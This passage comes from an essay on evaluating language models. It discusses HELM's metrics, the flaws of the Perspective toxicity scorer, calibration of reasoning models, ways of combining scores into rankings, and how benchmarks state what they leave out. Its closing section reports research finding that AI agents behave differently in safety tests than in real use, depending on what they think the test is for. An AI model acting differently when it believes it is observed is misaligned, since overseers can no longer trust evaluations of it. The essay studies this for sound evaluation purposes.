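Part of the correlation comes from the formulas. Robustness and fairness scores are calculated from accuracy and can't exceed it, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding depends partly on how they measured both. The choice of models also matters, because the 30 models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across that range, the weakest models tend to do badly on everything and the strongest do well. This produces a high correlation even if the best few models, which people usually choose from, differ a great deal.

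Individual results are a stronger reason to keep the extra metrics. The table shows some of the largest drops the team reported. "Surface" refers to the robustness changes and "social" to the changes of dialect, race or gender. RAFT is a collection of 11 practical classification tasks.

| Scenario | Model | Changes | Accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | TNLG v2 | Surface | 72.6% | 38.9% |
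| CivilComments | TNLG v2 | Surface | 60.1% | 40.9% |
| CivilComments | text-davinci-002 | Social | 66.8% | 46.3% |
| RAFT | text-davinci-002 | Social | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| HellaSwag | Cohere xlarge | Social | 81.1% | 66% |

The first two models in the table were the two most accurate overall, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have considered them first. On RAFT, text-davinci-002 was the only model whose score dropped significantly under the social changes. On HellaSwag, Cohere xlarge led TNLG v2 by 1.2 points on the original items but trailed it by almost two points on the altered ones.

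Differences between groups may also appear only when the text changes. OPT was right about 51.3% of the CivilComments items that mention Black people and 50.8% of those that mention White people. With typos and irregular spacing, its accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. OPT was hardly better than chance on the original text, so nobody should have used it for moderation, but someone who measured only accuracy might have concluded that it treated the two groups alike.

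These are extreme cases from a very large table, and the general correlation still holds. The perturbations add little to a rough ranking of many models, but they are necessary before deploying one model for one purpose, because the average relationship doesn't rule out a 34-point drop for that model. A sensible compromise is to rank all the models on accuracy and run the perturbed items only on the few still under consideration.

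The objection is weaker for the remaining categories, which did not vary regularly with accuracy. HellaSwag and OpenBookQA both test common sense, but more accurate models had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag (a correlation above 0.85) and were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (above 0.8). The most accurate model on HellaSwag, text-davinci-002, had an ECE of 0.286, which is very poor. An evaluator therefore can't infer calibration from accuracy, or even from calibration on a similar test.

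Some measures also conflicted. Models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly, with an average correlation above 0.5 between fairness and gender bias. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased, while davinci was nearly the opposite. On BBQ, a separate test for social prejudice, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices. There was no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across all the models, but within each family the larger versions were more accurate and less efficient.

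Toxicity had almost no correlation with anything, mainly because it hardly varied. On several question-answering scenarios, every model produced toxic text less than 1% of the time. This result is useful to a company planning an ordinary application, but it can't be used to rank the models. To see larger differences, the team used RealToxicityPrompts, a test in which models continue the beginnings of sentences from the web, some of them toxic.

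### How valid are the measures?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) applies concepts from psychology to AI tests. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *External validity* is the extent to which the result holds in other settings or for other kinds of subject. In Burden's example, a dog is given an intelligence test that is sound for humans and scores zero, at least partly because it can't read.

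Even HELM's accuracy scores have problems of this kind. Liang and colleagues found that ROUGE scores for summaries were much lower than their own reading of the summaries suggested, and largely did not reflect differences in quality. They also write that the validity of their bias measures "has largely not been verified".

The racial bias results on NarrativeQA are a good reason for caution. All but three models scored 0.667, the maximum. The formula uses lists of White, Hispanic and Asian surnames, and it gives the maximum to any model whose completions contain surnames from only one list, even if just one surname appears in total. The team noted that models rarely used the listed names in this scenario. There is also no list for Black people, and the White list includes Jackson and Williams, which are common surnames among Black Americans.

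Equal representation is also a questionable target for some tasks. An accurate summary of an article about a men's football match will mention more men than women. The team suggested that future measures account for the source text, to separate the model's tendencies from those of the articles.

The dialect changes replace individual words, but African American English also differs from Standard American English in other ways, including grammar. Liang and colleagues did not consider the result a strong simulation. They made every substitution they could, expecting this to overstate the disadvantage for speakers of the dialect, which they preferred to understating it. But the test could still understate the disadvantage, because word lists could miss difficulties that come from grammar. On film reviews, the automatic changes had similarly made GLM look far more robust than the contrast set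 did.

Real dialect text avoids this problem. HELM used tweets to test how well models predict African American and White English, in bits per byte (lower is better). OPT, the best model on this test, needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, about 40% more. This gap doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses on any particular task, so it can't replace the fairness score. But it suggests that evaluators should collect questions from actual speakers where they can.

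### The toxicity scorer

Perspective has the best-documented problems of all HELM's instruments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions for labelling the training data required only one of these two conditions. The scores also lack a fixed meaning, since a score of 0.5 does not indicate how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it.

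Perspective scores each text without its context, and an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. In Liang and colleagues' diagram explaining the toxicity metric, one of the three sample completions, "son of an immigrant grocer", counts as toxic.

The HELM team knew that the Perspective API had flaws. They chose it because other researchers had examined it thoroughly, whereas a newer classifier might have been better but would have had unknown weaknesses. This was reasonable in 2022, but it assumed the service would stay the same. Jigsaw, however, retrained the model without version numbers and did not announce every update.

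In April 2023, about half a year after HELM's release, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored its published RealToxicityPrompts completions with the updated Perspective API for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The share of toxic text changed for 13 of the 37 models then on the leaderboard, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a small change could move a model that far because the models had been so close together, so readers should not have relied on the exact order even before the update.

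Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model too. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, maintainers won't be able to rescore texts with Perspective, and no new model can receive a toxicity score comparable with HELM's.

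The old completions are still public, so researchers can score them and newer models' text with a different classifier. This would make the scores comparable again, though the ranking might change. To help test replacements for Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets.

### Missing probabilities and long reasoning

HELM's calibration metrics require a model to return the probability of each token. In 2022, the HELM team could not run five of the 30 models on tests that need these probabilities, such as HellaSwag, and AI21 Labs' interface returned incorrect probabilities for some completions. If a provider returns no probabilities, outsiders can't compute HELM's expected calibration error (ECE) or selective accuracy.

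For models that reason before answering, the probability of the final token would be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, even if it were available. By the time a model writes the letter D, its reasoning has usually already reached D as the answer, so the letter is very probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that standard calibration methods are typically designed for outputs that consist of a single answer. It distinguishes a model's confidence, before reasoning, that it can solve the question from its confidence, after reasoning, that its answer is correct.

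The simplest substitute is to ask the model for a numerical confidence in its answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with three open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, sampling ten responses to each question. Most of the stated confidences were one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a value below 0.5.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with an established method that rewards correct answers and penalises misplaced confidence. The reward for each response was z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The model's ECE fell during training, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not improve. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The trained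 model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the training worked. Anyone who uses stated confidence should therefore report AUROC or selective accuracy as well as ECE.

It is also debatable whether stated confidence measures uncertainty at all. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that the number may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. The paper argues for measuring it anyway because users and automated systems receive it. If a model reports high confidence in a wrong answer, the damage is the same wherever the number came from. This is a good argument for including stated confidence in an evaluation, but it should be reported separately from HELM's token-based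 figures because they measure a different quantity. Another option is to sample several answers and count how often they agree, which requires no probabilities but takes several times as much computation.

Evaluators can still measure robustness and fairness, since both require only the model's input and output text. But the worst-case formula for both implicitly assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question. If a model answers with some randomness and has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt, its chance of being right on both the original and an altered version is 64%, even if the alteration has no effect. An evaluator can correct for this by running the original item twice and using that result as the baseline.

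Long reasoning supplies text in multiple-choice scenarios that could be scored for bias and toxicity, so in principle HELM's eight empty cells could now be filled. Evaluators would first have to decide whether reasoning that no user sees should count. They would also need a scorer that can handle long text, because Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective processes only the first 501 characters.

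Efficiency matters more than it did in 2022. The output term in HELM's time formula was tiny when a model answered with one letter, but it can account for most of the wait when a model generates thousands of tokens of reasoning. Manik and Wang measured response time and peak memory for seven open models on the same type of Nvidia processor, with one question at a time. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored almost as well as the best model and needed less memory, so someone with limited hardware might choose it. For closed models, outsiders can record the waiting time, the number of tokens billed and the price, but they can't know the energy used for each answer unless the provider publishes it.

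## How can many scores be turned into one ranking?

A score matrix ranks two models only if one *Pareto dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good in every cell and better in at least one. A full ranking therefore needs a rule for weighing cells against each other.

Even a small matrix of scores can leave many pairs of models unranked. In 2025, Stanford CRFM published a Long Context leaderboard with 11 models, five tasks and one accuracy score per task. The models form 55 pairs, and one model dominates the other in only 25 of them. GPT-4.1 came first on three tasks and second on a fourth, but it dominates only six of its ten rivals. It fails to dominate Llama 4 Maverick because it scored 0.214 on the remaining task and Maverick scored 0.215, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 items per task. Adding metrics such as calibration or toxicity could only increase the number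 of unranked pairs.

Liang and colleagues do not believe that any single way of combining the scores could suit every user and circumstance. They still think single numbers help people make decisions, and compare them to GDP and calorie counts, which are useful although they leave out a great deal. The team ordered HELM's leaderboard by mean win rate.

### Mean win rate

To calculate a model's mean win rate, the evaluator finds the share of the other models that it beats on each scenario, then averages those shares:

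Mean win rate = (1/S) × Σ_s (models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

S is the number of scenarios and M is the number of models. A model that came first on every scenario would score 1.

The formula doesn't need a common unit. Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average HELM's different accuracy measures, but wins can be counted on any scale. They also acknowledged that a mean win rate has no meaning in isolation. A score of 0.66 may be excellent or poor, depending on how strong the other models are.

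*fev-bench* (2025), a paper on a forecasting benchmark, proves that the mean win rate gives the same order as the average rank if ties count as half a win. The mean win rate is therefore a version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method in which each voter gives candidates points by position. Here the scenarios are the voters and the models are the candidates.

Two models can swap places in a ranking by mean win rate when other models join, as they can under the Borda count. Suppose A beats B on scenarios 1 and 2, and B beats A on scenario 3. Then two more models, C and D, join the leaderboard.

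| | Two models | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, best to worst | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Scenario 2, best to worst | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Scenario 3, best to worst | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Mean win rate of A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean win rate of B | 0.33 | 0.78 |

A now beats all three rivals on two scenarios and none on the third, so its rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. B beats two of its three rivals on scenarios 1 and 2 and all of them on scenario 3, so its rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78. B has overtaken A, although neither model's scores changed. C and D are worse than B on every scenario, but they rank between B and A on scenario 3, which widens B's lead there from one place to three, while A's leads on the other scenarios stay at one place.

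### Reversals on real leaderboards

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found such a case in HELM's results for 37 models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL took the top two places, but their order depended on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a low-ranked model. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to happen often, because developers tend to release a model in several sizes. The largest version usually beats the smaller ones on every scenario, while competing models beat those smaller versions only on some. A developer could exploit the ranking rule by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model.

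The two leading models were probably close from the start. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled HELM's test data, neighbouring models near the top swapped places about 22% of the time, and they concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM. The reversal is therefore good evidence that readers should not have relied on the difference between first and second place, though it is only weak evidence that HELM had put the wrong model first.

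Reversals also occur when the evaluator combines metrics instead of scenarios. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on HELM's MMLU leaderboard by their average position on accuracy, response time and answer length. They found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. On high school world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models but fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, when Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude.

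This problem is more common in some settings than in others. *Better than Average* (2021) examines Bradley–Terry ratings, which estimate each system's strength from its wins against the others. These ratings can also change when a new system arrives, but a search of the paper's data found no such case with more than ten test items.

An evaluator can prevent these reversals by comparing every model with the same fixed list of reference models. Adding new models then cannot change the order of older ones. The choice of reference models still affects the order, so the evaluator has to publish the list.

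Mean win rates also depend on how the evaluator groups datasets and handles missing scores. HELM gives each scenario equal weight, whether it contains one dataset or, like RAFT, 11. Suppose one model wins on two datasets and its rival wins on two others. If the evaluator merges the first two into one scenario, the first model has one win and two losses. HELM's formula skips missing scores. In an example by Perlitz and colleagues, a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, but it would average 0.9 if its developer did not report the last result.

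However, the mean win rate is harder to manipulate than the mean score by training on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each of 22 models on HELM's MMLU leaderboard, how many subjects its developer would have to train on to reach first place. The median was 44.5 of the 57 subjects under the mean win rate, but only 16 under the mean score. Near-perfect scores on a few subjects can raise a model's mean score above every competitor's, whereas each subject can add to its win rate only the wins it did not already have. The calculation assumes that training on a subject puts the model first in it. It also keeps the list of competitors fixed, so it does not cover manipulation by adding damaged copies.

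### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Majority voting avoids the dependence on other models. The evaluator compares two models at a time and prefers the one that is better on more metrics. But the results may not form a ranking at all, as Gordienko and colleagues show in *Beyond Arrow* with three models on the MMLU subject of formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
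| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 bytes |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so majority voting produces no winner. It also gives answers that are a fraction of a byte shorter as much weight as 25 points of accuracy, though few people would choose a model for such a small difference in length.

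The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule based only on rankings can turn every possible set of votes into a consistent order and also meet three modest conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the result also puts A above B.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.

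The mean win rate violates the last condition, while majority voting sometimes fails to produce a consistent order.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of votes, but real metrics produce a narrower range. When Gordienko and colleagues applied majority voting to small groups of models on HELM's MMLU results, it gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A ranking is therefore easiest to produce when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, but using several metrics also adds the least information in that case.

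### Mean scores

A mean score is a model's average score across the scenarios. Adding or removing a model doesn't change the other models' means. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because a mean uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But the evaluator has to assume that a difference of 0.1 matters equally on every scenario.

The Long Context leaderboard, which ranks models by mean score, illustrates the effect of this assumption. Scores on one question-answering task ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. On the summarisation task, where the metric is word overlap with a reference summary, they ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176. Rising from last place to first on question answering adds 0.070 to a model's mean score, while the same rise on summarisation adds 0.013. Question answering has about five times as much influence on the ranking because its scores are more spread out.

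The two rules give different rankings for this leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score (0.530) and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth (0.519). By mean win rate, calculated from the same table, Maverick is second (0.70) and GPT-4.1 mini is tied for fourth (0.64). Maverick scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, though by only 0.001 on summarisation. GPT-4.1 mini scores higher on the other two, by 0.04 and 0.09. The win rate counts only which model scores higher on each task, so the size of these margins affects only the mean score.

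An evaluator can rescale each scenario's scores before averaging them. Setting the worst listed model to 0 and the best to 1 gives every scenario the same range, but it makes the scores depend on the list of models again. Fixed end points, such as the score expected from guessing and a perfect score, avoid this. They work well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for summaries, because even an excellent summary rarely uses the same words as the reference.

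### MedHELM's two leaders

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) published both kinds of ranking for MedHELM, the medical version of HELM with 35 benchmarks. The table shows six of the nine models they tested, with the estimated cost of evaluating each.

| Model | Mean win rate | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | $1,806 |
| o3-mini | 0.64 | 0.77 | $1,722 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.73 | $1,537 |
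| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.73 | $1,413 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.70 | $815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.71 | $805 |

DeepSeek R1 ranks first by win rate, and o3-mini ranks first by average score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini also change places between the two rankings. R1's lead in win rate is only 0.02, or about six of the 280 comparisons each model has (35 benchmarks with eight opponents on each).

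The results by category are more useful to a hospital than either ranking. R1 scored highest in communicating with patients (0.89), while o3-mini led in clinical decision support (0.76) and research assistance (0.75). The two tied at 0.85 for writing clinical notes. A hospital that wants help with diagnoses has a reason to prefer o3-mini, whichever model ranks first overall.

### Do all weights encode values?

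Both of MedHELM's rankings give every benchmark the same weight, so categories with more benchmarks count more. Clinical decision support, with ten benchmarks, counts twice as much as administration, with five. A hospital that mainly wants to reduce paperwork would choose different weights.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that nobody can design a value-neutral benchmark or should try to. It compares benchmarks with IQ tests, which also combine many tasks into one number. Calling someone "intelligent" both describes and praises them, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves judging what is worth being good at.

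One possible reply is to derive the weights statistically. Intelligence researchers do something similar with Spearman's *g*, a factor calculated from the correlations between people's results on different tests. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, this does not remove the value judgement. Someone still decides which abilities matter for a given purpose, and researchers have long worried that *g* may vary with the set of tests. Weights derived from correlations between benchmarks would have the same problem, because someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

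The argument is convincing, but some results hold under almost any reasonable weights, and evaluators can check which ones do. On the Long Context leaderboard, GPT-4.1's hold on first place is much more secure than GPT-4.1 mini's hold on second. Palmyra X5 beats GPT-4.1 only at retrieving passages from long conversations. If the other four tasks shared the remaining weight equally, retrieval would need about 68% of the total for Palmyra to come out ahead. Maverick overtakes GPT-4.1 mini once the weight on multiple-choice questions about novels rises from 20% to just over 30%.

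### Alternatives to a single official ranking

Users can set their own weights if the evaluator publishes the full matrix. This suits an organisation that knows what it will use a model for. Other users may have no good basis for choosing weights, and a developer can search for weights that favour its own model. It helps if users choose their weights before they see the scores.

A Pareto chart compares models on two measures, such as quality and cost, without weighting them. It highlights the frontier, which is the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, has one. Gemini 4 Argon is on the frontier, with a rating of 1,537 at a median cost of $0.04 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum setting, is not, because it has a lower rating (1,504) and costs more ($0.14). The chart omits 301 models for which Arena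 has too little cost data.

However, someone still has to decide how to calculate the quality axis. Bedi and colleagues' MedHELM chart uses the mean win rate, which puts DeepSeek R1 on the frontier because no model has a higher rate. R1 would not be on the frontier if the chart used the average score, because o3-mini scores higher and costs less. Pareto comparisons also rule out fewer models as the number of dimensions grows. On the five Long Context tasks, Llama 4 Scout is only eighth by mean score, but no model dominates it because it is slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at summarisation.

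Evaluators can also show several rankings side by side, as MedHELM does. If the same model leads under every rule, the choice of rule doesn't affect first place; otherwise, readers know to check the individual scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) compares several voting rules on the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE and finds that the rankings depend on the rule, so such disagreements also occur outside HELM.

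A shortlist is often enough for someone who only needs to choose a model. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues recommend starting with majority voting and reporting the full ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, the evaluator looks for a model that beats every other. If none does, the shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and the user chooses among them by what matters most for the application. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. Forty gave a consistent ranking, 21 others had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 produced a shortlist smaller than the full list of models.

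## How can a benchmark state what it leaves out?

Designers can say what a benchmark leaves out only if they know what it could have included. HELM's taxonomy lists those options, so the account of what is missing depends on the quality of the taxonomy and the rules for selecting from it.

### From 22 conference tracks to six tasks

Liang and colleagues went through the 22 subject tracks of the ACL 2022 conference and listed the tasks they considered standard in each field. For the summarisation track, they listed summarisation and sentence compression, and for the ethics track, hate speech detection and fake news detection. They found no standard tasks for five tracks, including interpretability. They acknowledge that their judgement of what was standard was partly subjective.

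They then removed tasks unsuitable for English text-only models, such as translation and describing images. From the rest, they kept those they judged "user-facing", meaning that people encounter them directly in an application. This excluded named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in a text), which is usually a step inside a larger system. The five remaining tasks were question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. The team added miscellaneous text classification to represent less common uses.

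*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* calls its omission of data-to-text tasks an oversight. These tasks, such as writing a match report from a table of results, are user-facing too. Readers could have found the same mistake because the paper includes both its list of tasks and its rule for choosing them.

The method works less well for domains and languages. The team never listed all the possible genres, periods and groups of people, and did not try to list the world's languages, so there is no complete list of either to compare the benchmark with. They also aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, not in combination. A benchmark built this way can include toxicity detection and text by minority speakers without ever testing toxicity detection on that text.

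The choice of scenarios affects how models rank as well as what the benchmark covers. Nine of the 16 core scenarios test question answering and one tests sentiment analysis, so question answering has nine times as much influence on the mean win rate as sentiment analysis. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, who reject the idea of a value-neutral benchmark, credit HELM with openly treating its choice of tasks as a value judgement.

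### The five kinds of gap

Liang and colleagues sort what is missing into scenarios, metrics, targeted evaluations, models and adaptation.

The 2022 benchmark's scenarios included no medical, financial, educational or customer-service text, although language technology was spreading in all four sectors. The team singled out provenance among the missing metrics, meaning whether a reader can trace an answer to a credible source. The missing targeted evaluations included planning, automated spam and automated fraud.

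HELM left out models for several reasons. Some had come out too close to HELM's publication. Google and DeepMind had described PaLM and Gopher in papers but not given the team access. Other models may run inside products without the public knowing they exist, so nobody can list them by name.

For adaptation, HELM tested models only with prompts and left out fine-tuning, which many companies do with their own data. GPT-J did not do particularly well in HELM, but the team thought it might still suit many users because it is small and easy to fine-tune.

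### Untested, poorly tested and unlisted uses

An omission causes the least confusion when the taxonomy lists the use that the benchmark doesn't test. For example, a hospital that looks for clinical notes in HELM's 2022 results finds none and knows that it needs another test.

A doubtful proxy is more likely to mislead than a missing score, because readers may rely on the number. HELM used a collection of texts called ICE to cover the English of different countries. It measured only how well models predict those texts, since this requires no labelled questions and answers. But GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM were among the best at predicting text, while text-davinci-002, TNLG v2 and Anthropic-LM were the most accurate on the core scenarios. Someone who used the ICE scores to choose a chatbot for an English-speaking country might pick a model that answers questions badly. Liang and colleagues say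 these dialects need tests based on real uses.

Some uses are not in the taxonomy. Liang and colleagues concede that nobody can write a complete list of tasks, because people think of some tasks only after they have seen what the technology can do. Writing advertising copy was one such omission, and OpenAI's published examples of what its models could do included many other uses that researchers had rarely studied. A benchmark can cover its whole taxonomy, as MedHELM's developers claim theirs does, and still miss such uses.

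Designers can say where and when they got their list of uses, even though they can't report the uses missing from it. A reader who knows that HELM's tasks come from a 2022 research conference can guess that HELM will miss commercial uses and anything that became popular later.

### Burden's critique

Burden calls HELM one of the better large benchmarks and credits its designers with describing its limits systematically. He objects that its breadth across tasks hides thin coverage within them. One dataset of English film reviews, IMDB, represents all of sentiment analysis. Both summarisation datasets consist of news articles, so high scores on them provide little evidence that a model can summarise academic papers well.

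Burden imagines a program that can't recognise sentiment. It identifies the film, looks up the average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. The program might do quite well on IMDB, because most reviews of a popular film are favourable. HELM's contrast sets would expose it, since they include edited reviews of the same film with the opposite verdict. Burden says HELM has only one sentiment dataset because the contrast sets were slow to produce. He describes the result as "narrow but very dense".

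He also objects that an average score is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed on a new item. If a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, a user still doesn't know whether it has trouble with a particular genre or style. Burden would rather measure how success depends on the demands of each item. For a program that solves mazes, the evaluator would report the size of the largest maze the program can reliably solve instead of the percentage it solved. A user could then predict the result on a new maze from its size, and the measurement would stay the same even if the test had contained more easy mazes.

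HELM's results on RAFT support Burden's concern. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was consistently accurate on most of the 11 classification tasks, but it scored 40.8% on deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, while several other models scored 97.5%. Its general record on text classification would have been a poor guide for anyone who needed a model for that task.

One possible reply is that HELM was built to compare models, which requires less than predicting individual answers. Burden agrees that it is useful for comparison. But the RAFT result shows that model rankings can also change from one dataset to the next, so this reply defends only rough comparisons.

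Another reply is that complete coverage would take too much work. Sentiment analysis alone would need 200 datasets to cover every combination of ten genres, four periods and five groups of writers. This is a good reason not to demand complete coverage, but it does not justify stopping at one dataset. A second, on product reviews or political speeches, would test whether the ranking holds outside film.

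Burden acknowledges that his alternative is also difficult, because the evaluator has to understand what makes an item hard. Size is an obvious candidate for mazes, but there is no equally simple measure of how hard it is to judge the sentiment of a review. Other researchers can look for patterns in HELM's published answers, but Burden doubts that the answers can explain much, because the items do not vary systematically.

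On balance, the critique undermines HELM's labels more than its data. "Sentiment in English film reviews" would describe the IMDB score accurately, and changing the label would have no downside.

### Standard forms and measured coverage

Two recent projects try to make statements about coverage more systematic. *Eval Factsheets*, by Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025), proposes a standard form for documenting any evaluation. The form has 27 questions, some of them mandatory, in five sections that cover who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how the scoring works and how reliable it is. The last section has a field for known limitations.

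They tried the form on three well-known benchmarks. Their card for ImageNet lists problems including an estimated 5% of wrong labels, outdated categories and a bias towards Western settings. The card for HumanEval, a coding test from OpenAI, lists its small size (164 problems), its restriction to Python and the risk of contamination from its public test cases. The card for MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, lists the judge's preference for certain styles.

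A standard form makes omissions easier to notice because empty fields are visible. But it can't ensure that the answers are useful, and it records only the limitations that the person filling it in has thought of.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAME, a method that starts from a list of a field's concepts and generates questions to cover it. An expert chooses textbooks, and each chapter becomes a "competency" that the benchmark has to test. One language model works out a chain of reasoning from the chapter and then writes a multiple-choice question that requires it. Another model checks the result. The team produced 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from 84 chapters for $515. Experts then spent 118 hours checking samples of the questions.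 In the random samples, they found three wrong answers among 100 machine-learning questions and none among 102 finance questions.

Because the list of competencies is explicit, Islam and colleagues can measure how evenly a benchmark covers it. They use normalised entropy:

Coverage = −Σ_i p_i log(p_i) / log(N)

N is the number of competencies and p_i is the share of questions on competency i. A benchmark that spreads its questions evenly across competencies scores 1, and one with all its questions on a single competency scores 0. A benchmark with four competencies that puts 70% of its questions on one and 10% on each of the others scores 0.68.

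FLAME's machine-learning benchmark scored 0.98 for coverage, compared with 0.81 for the relevant questions in MMLU-Pro and 0.68 for those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The comparison favours FLAME because the team generated its questions from the same list of competencies it used to measure coverage. Humanity's Last Exam also had only 21 relevant questions, so it could not have scored 1 on any list of more than 21 competencies.

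Covering all chapters evenly is not necessarily the right target, since some matter more in practice than others. The measure also can't detect topics missing from the textbooks. The personal finance source dates from 2012, so later financial products are unlisted, as advertising copy was in HELM. Still, the detailed results show why coverage within a field matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 performed similarly on recommender systems but very differently on online and sequential learning, so a benchmark that left out either topic would have given a different impression of the two models.

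### What makes a statement informative?

An informative statement of what a benchmark leaves out names a specific gap, its likely effect on the ranking, and what would fill it. A warning that results may not generalise is less informative, because almost any benchmark could carry it. The table shows how well two of Bordes and colleagues' cards and two statements by HELM's designers meet these criteria.

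| Statement | Likely effect on the ranking | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet has outdated categories | Not given | Not given |
| HumanEval covers only Python | Not given | MultiPL-E, a version in several programming languages |
| HELM has no medical text | Not given | New datasets, in general terms |
| HELM has no results for PaLM or Gopher | The team expected both to be quite accurate | Access for researchers, arranged with the developers |

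Only the statement about PaLM and Gopher passes fully, because readers can learn from it that the top of the 2022 ranking might change, and in which direction. The other statements describe real gaps, but readers can't tell whether filling them would reverse the ranking or leave it unchanged.

Designers often don't know the effect of an omission, and admitting this is better than guessing. They can run a few models on a small sample from the missing domain to see whether the models' ranking changes. If they can't do that, writing "effect unknown" is still more useful than a long list in which every limitation appears equally serious.

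The test also helps with limitations that designers do state. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of FLAME's questions depends on the models that write and check them. Those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the 12 tested. This probably helps or hurts their scores in particular, and comparing results on questions written by a different pair of models would show by how much.

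### Models that recognise a test

HELM's 2022 lists do not include a gap that has since become important. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Its score may then be a poor proxy for its behaviour in use, even if the scenario, metric and adaptation are all well chosen.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured this gap at OpenAI by comparing how six models acted in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests give an agent a long task in which it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

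The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to explain part of the difference. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions.

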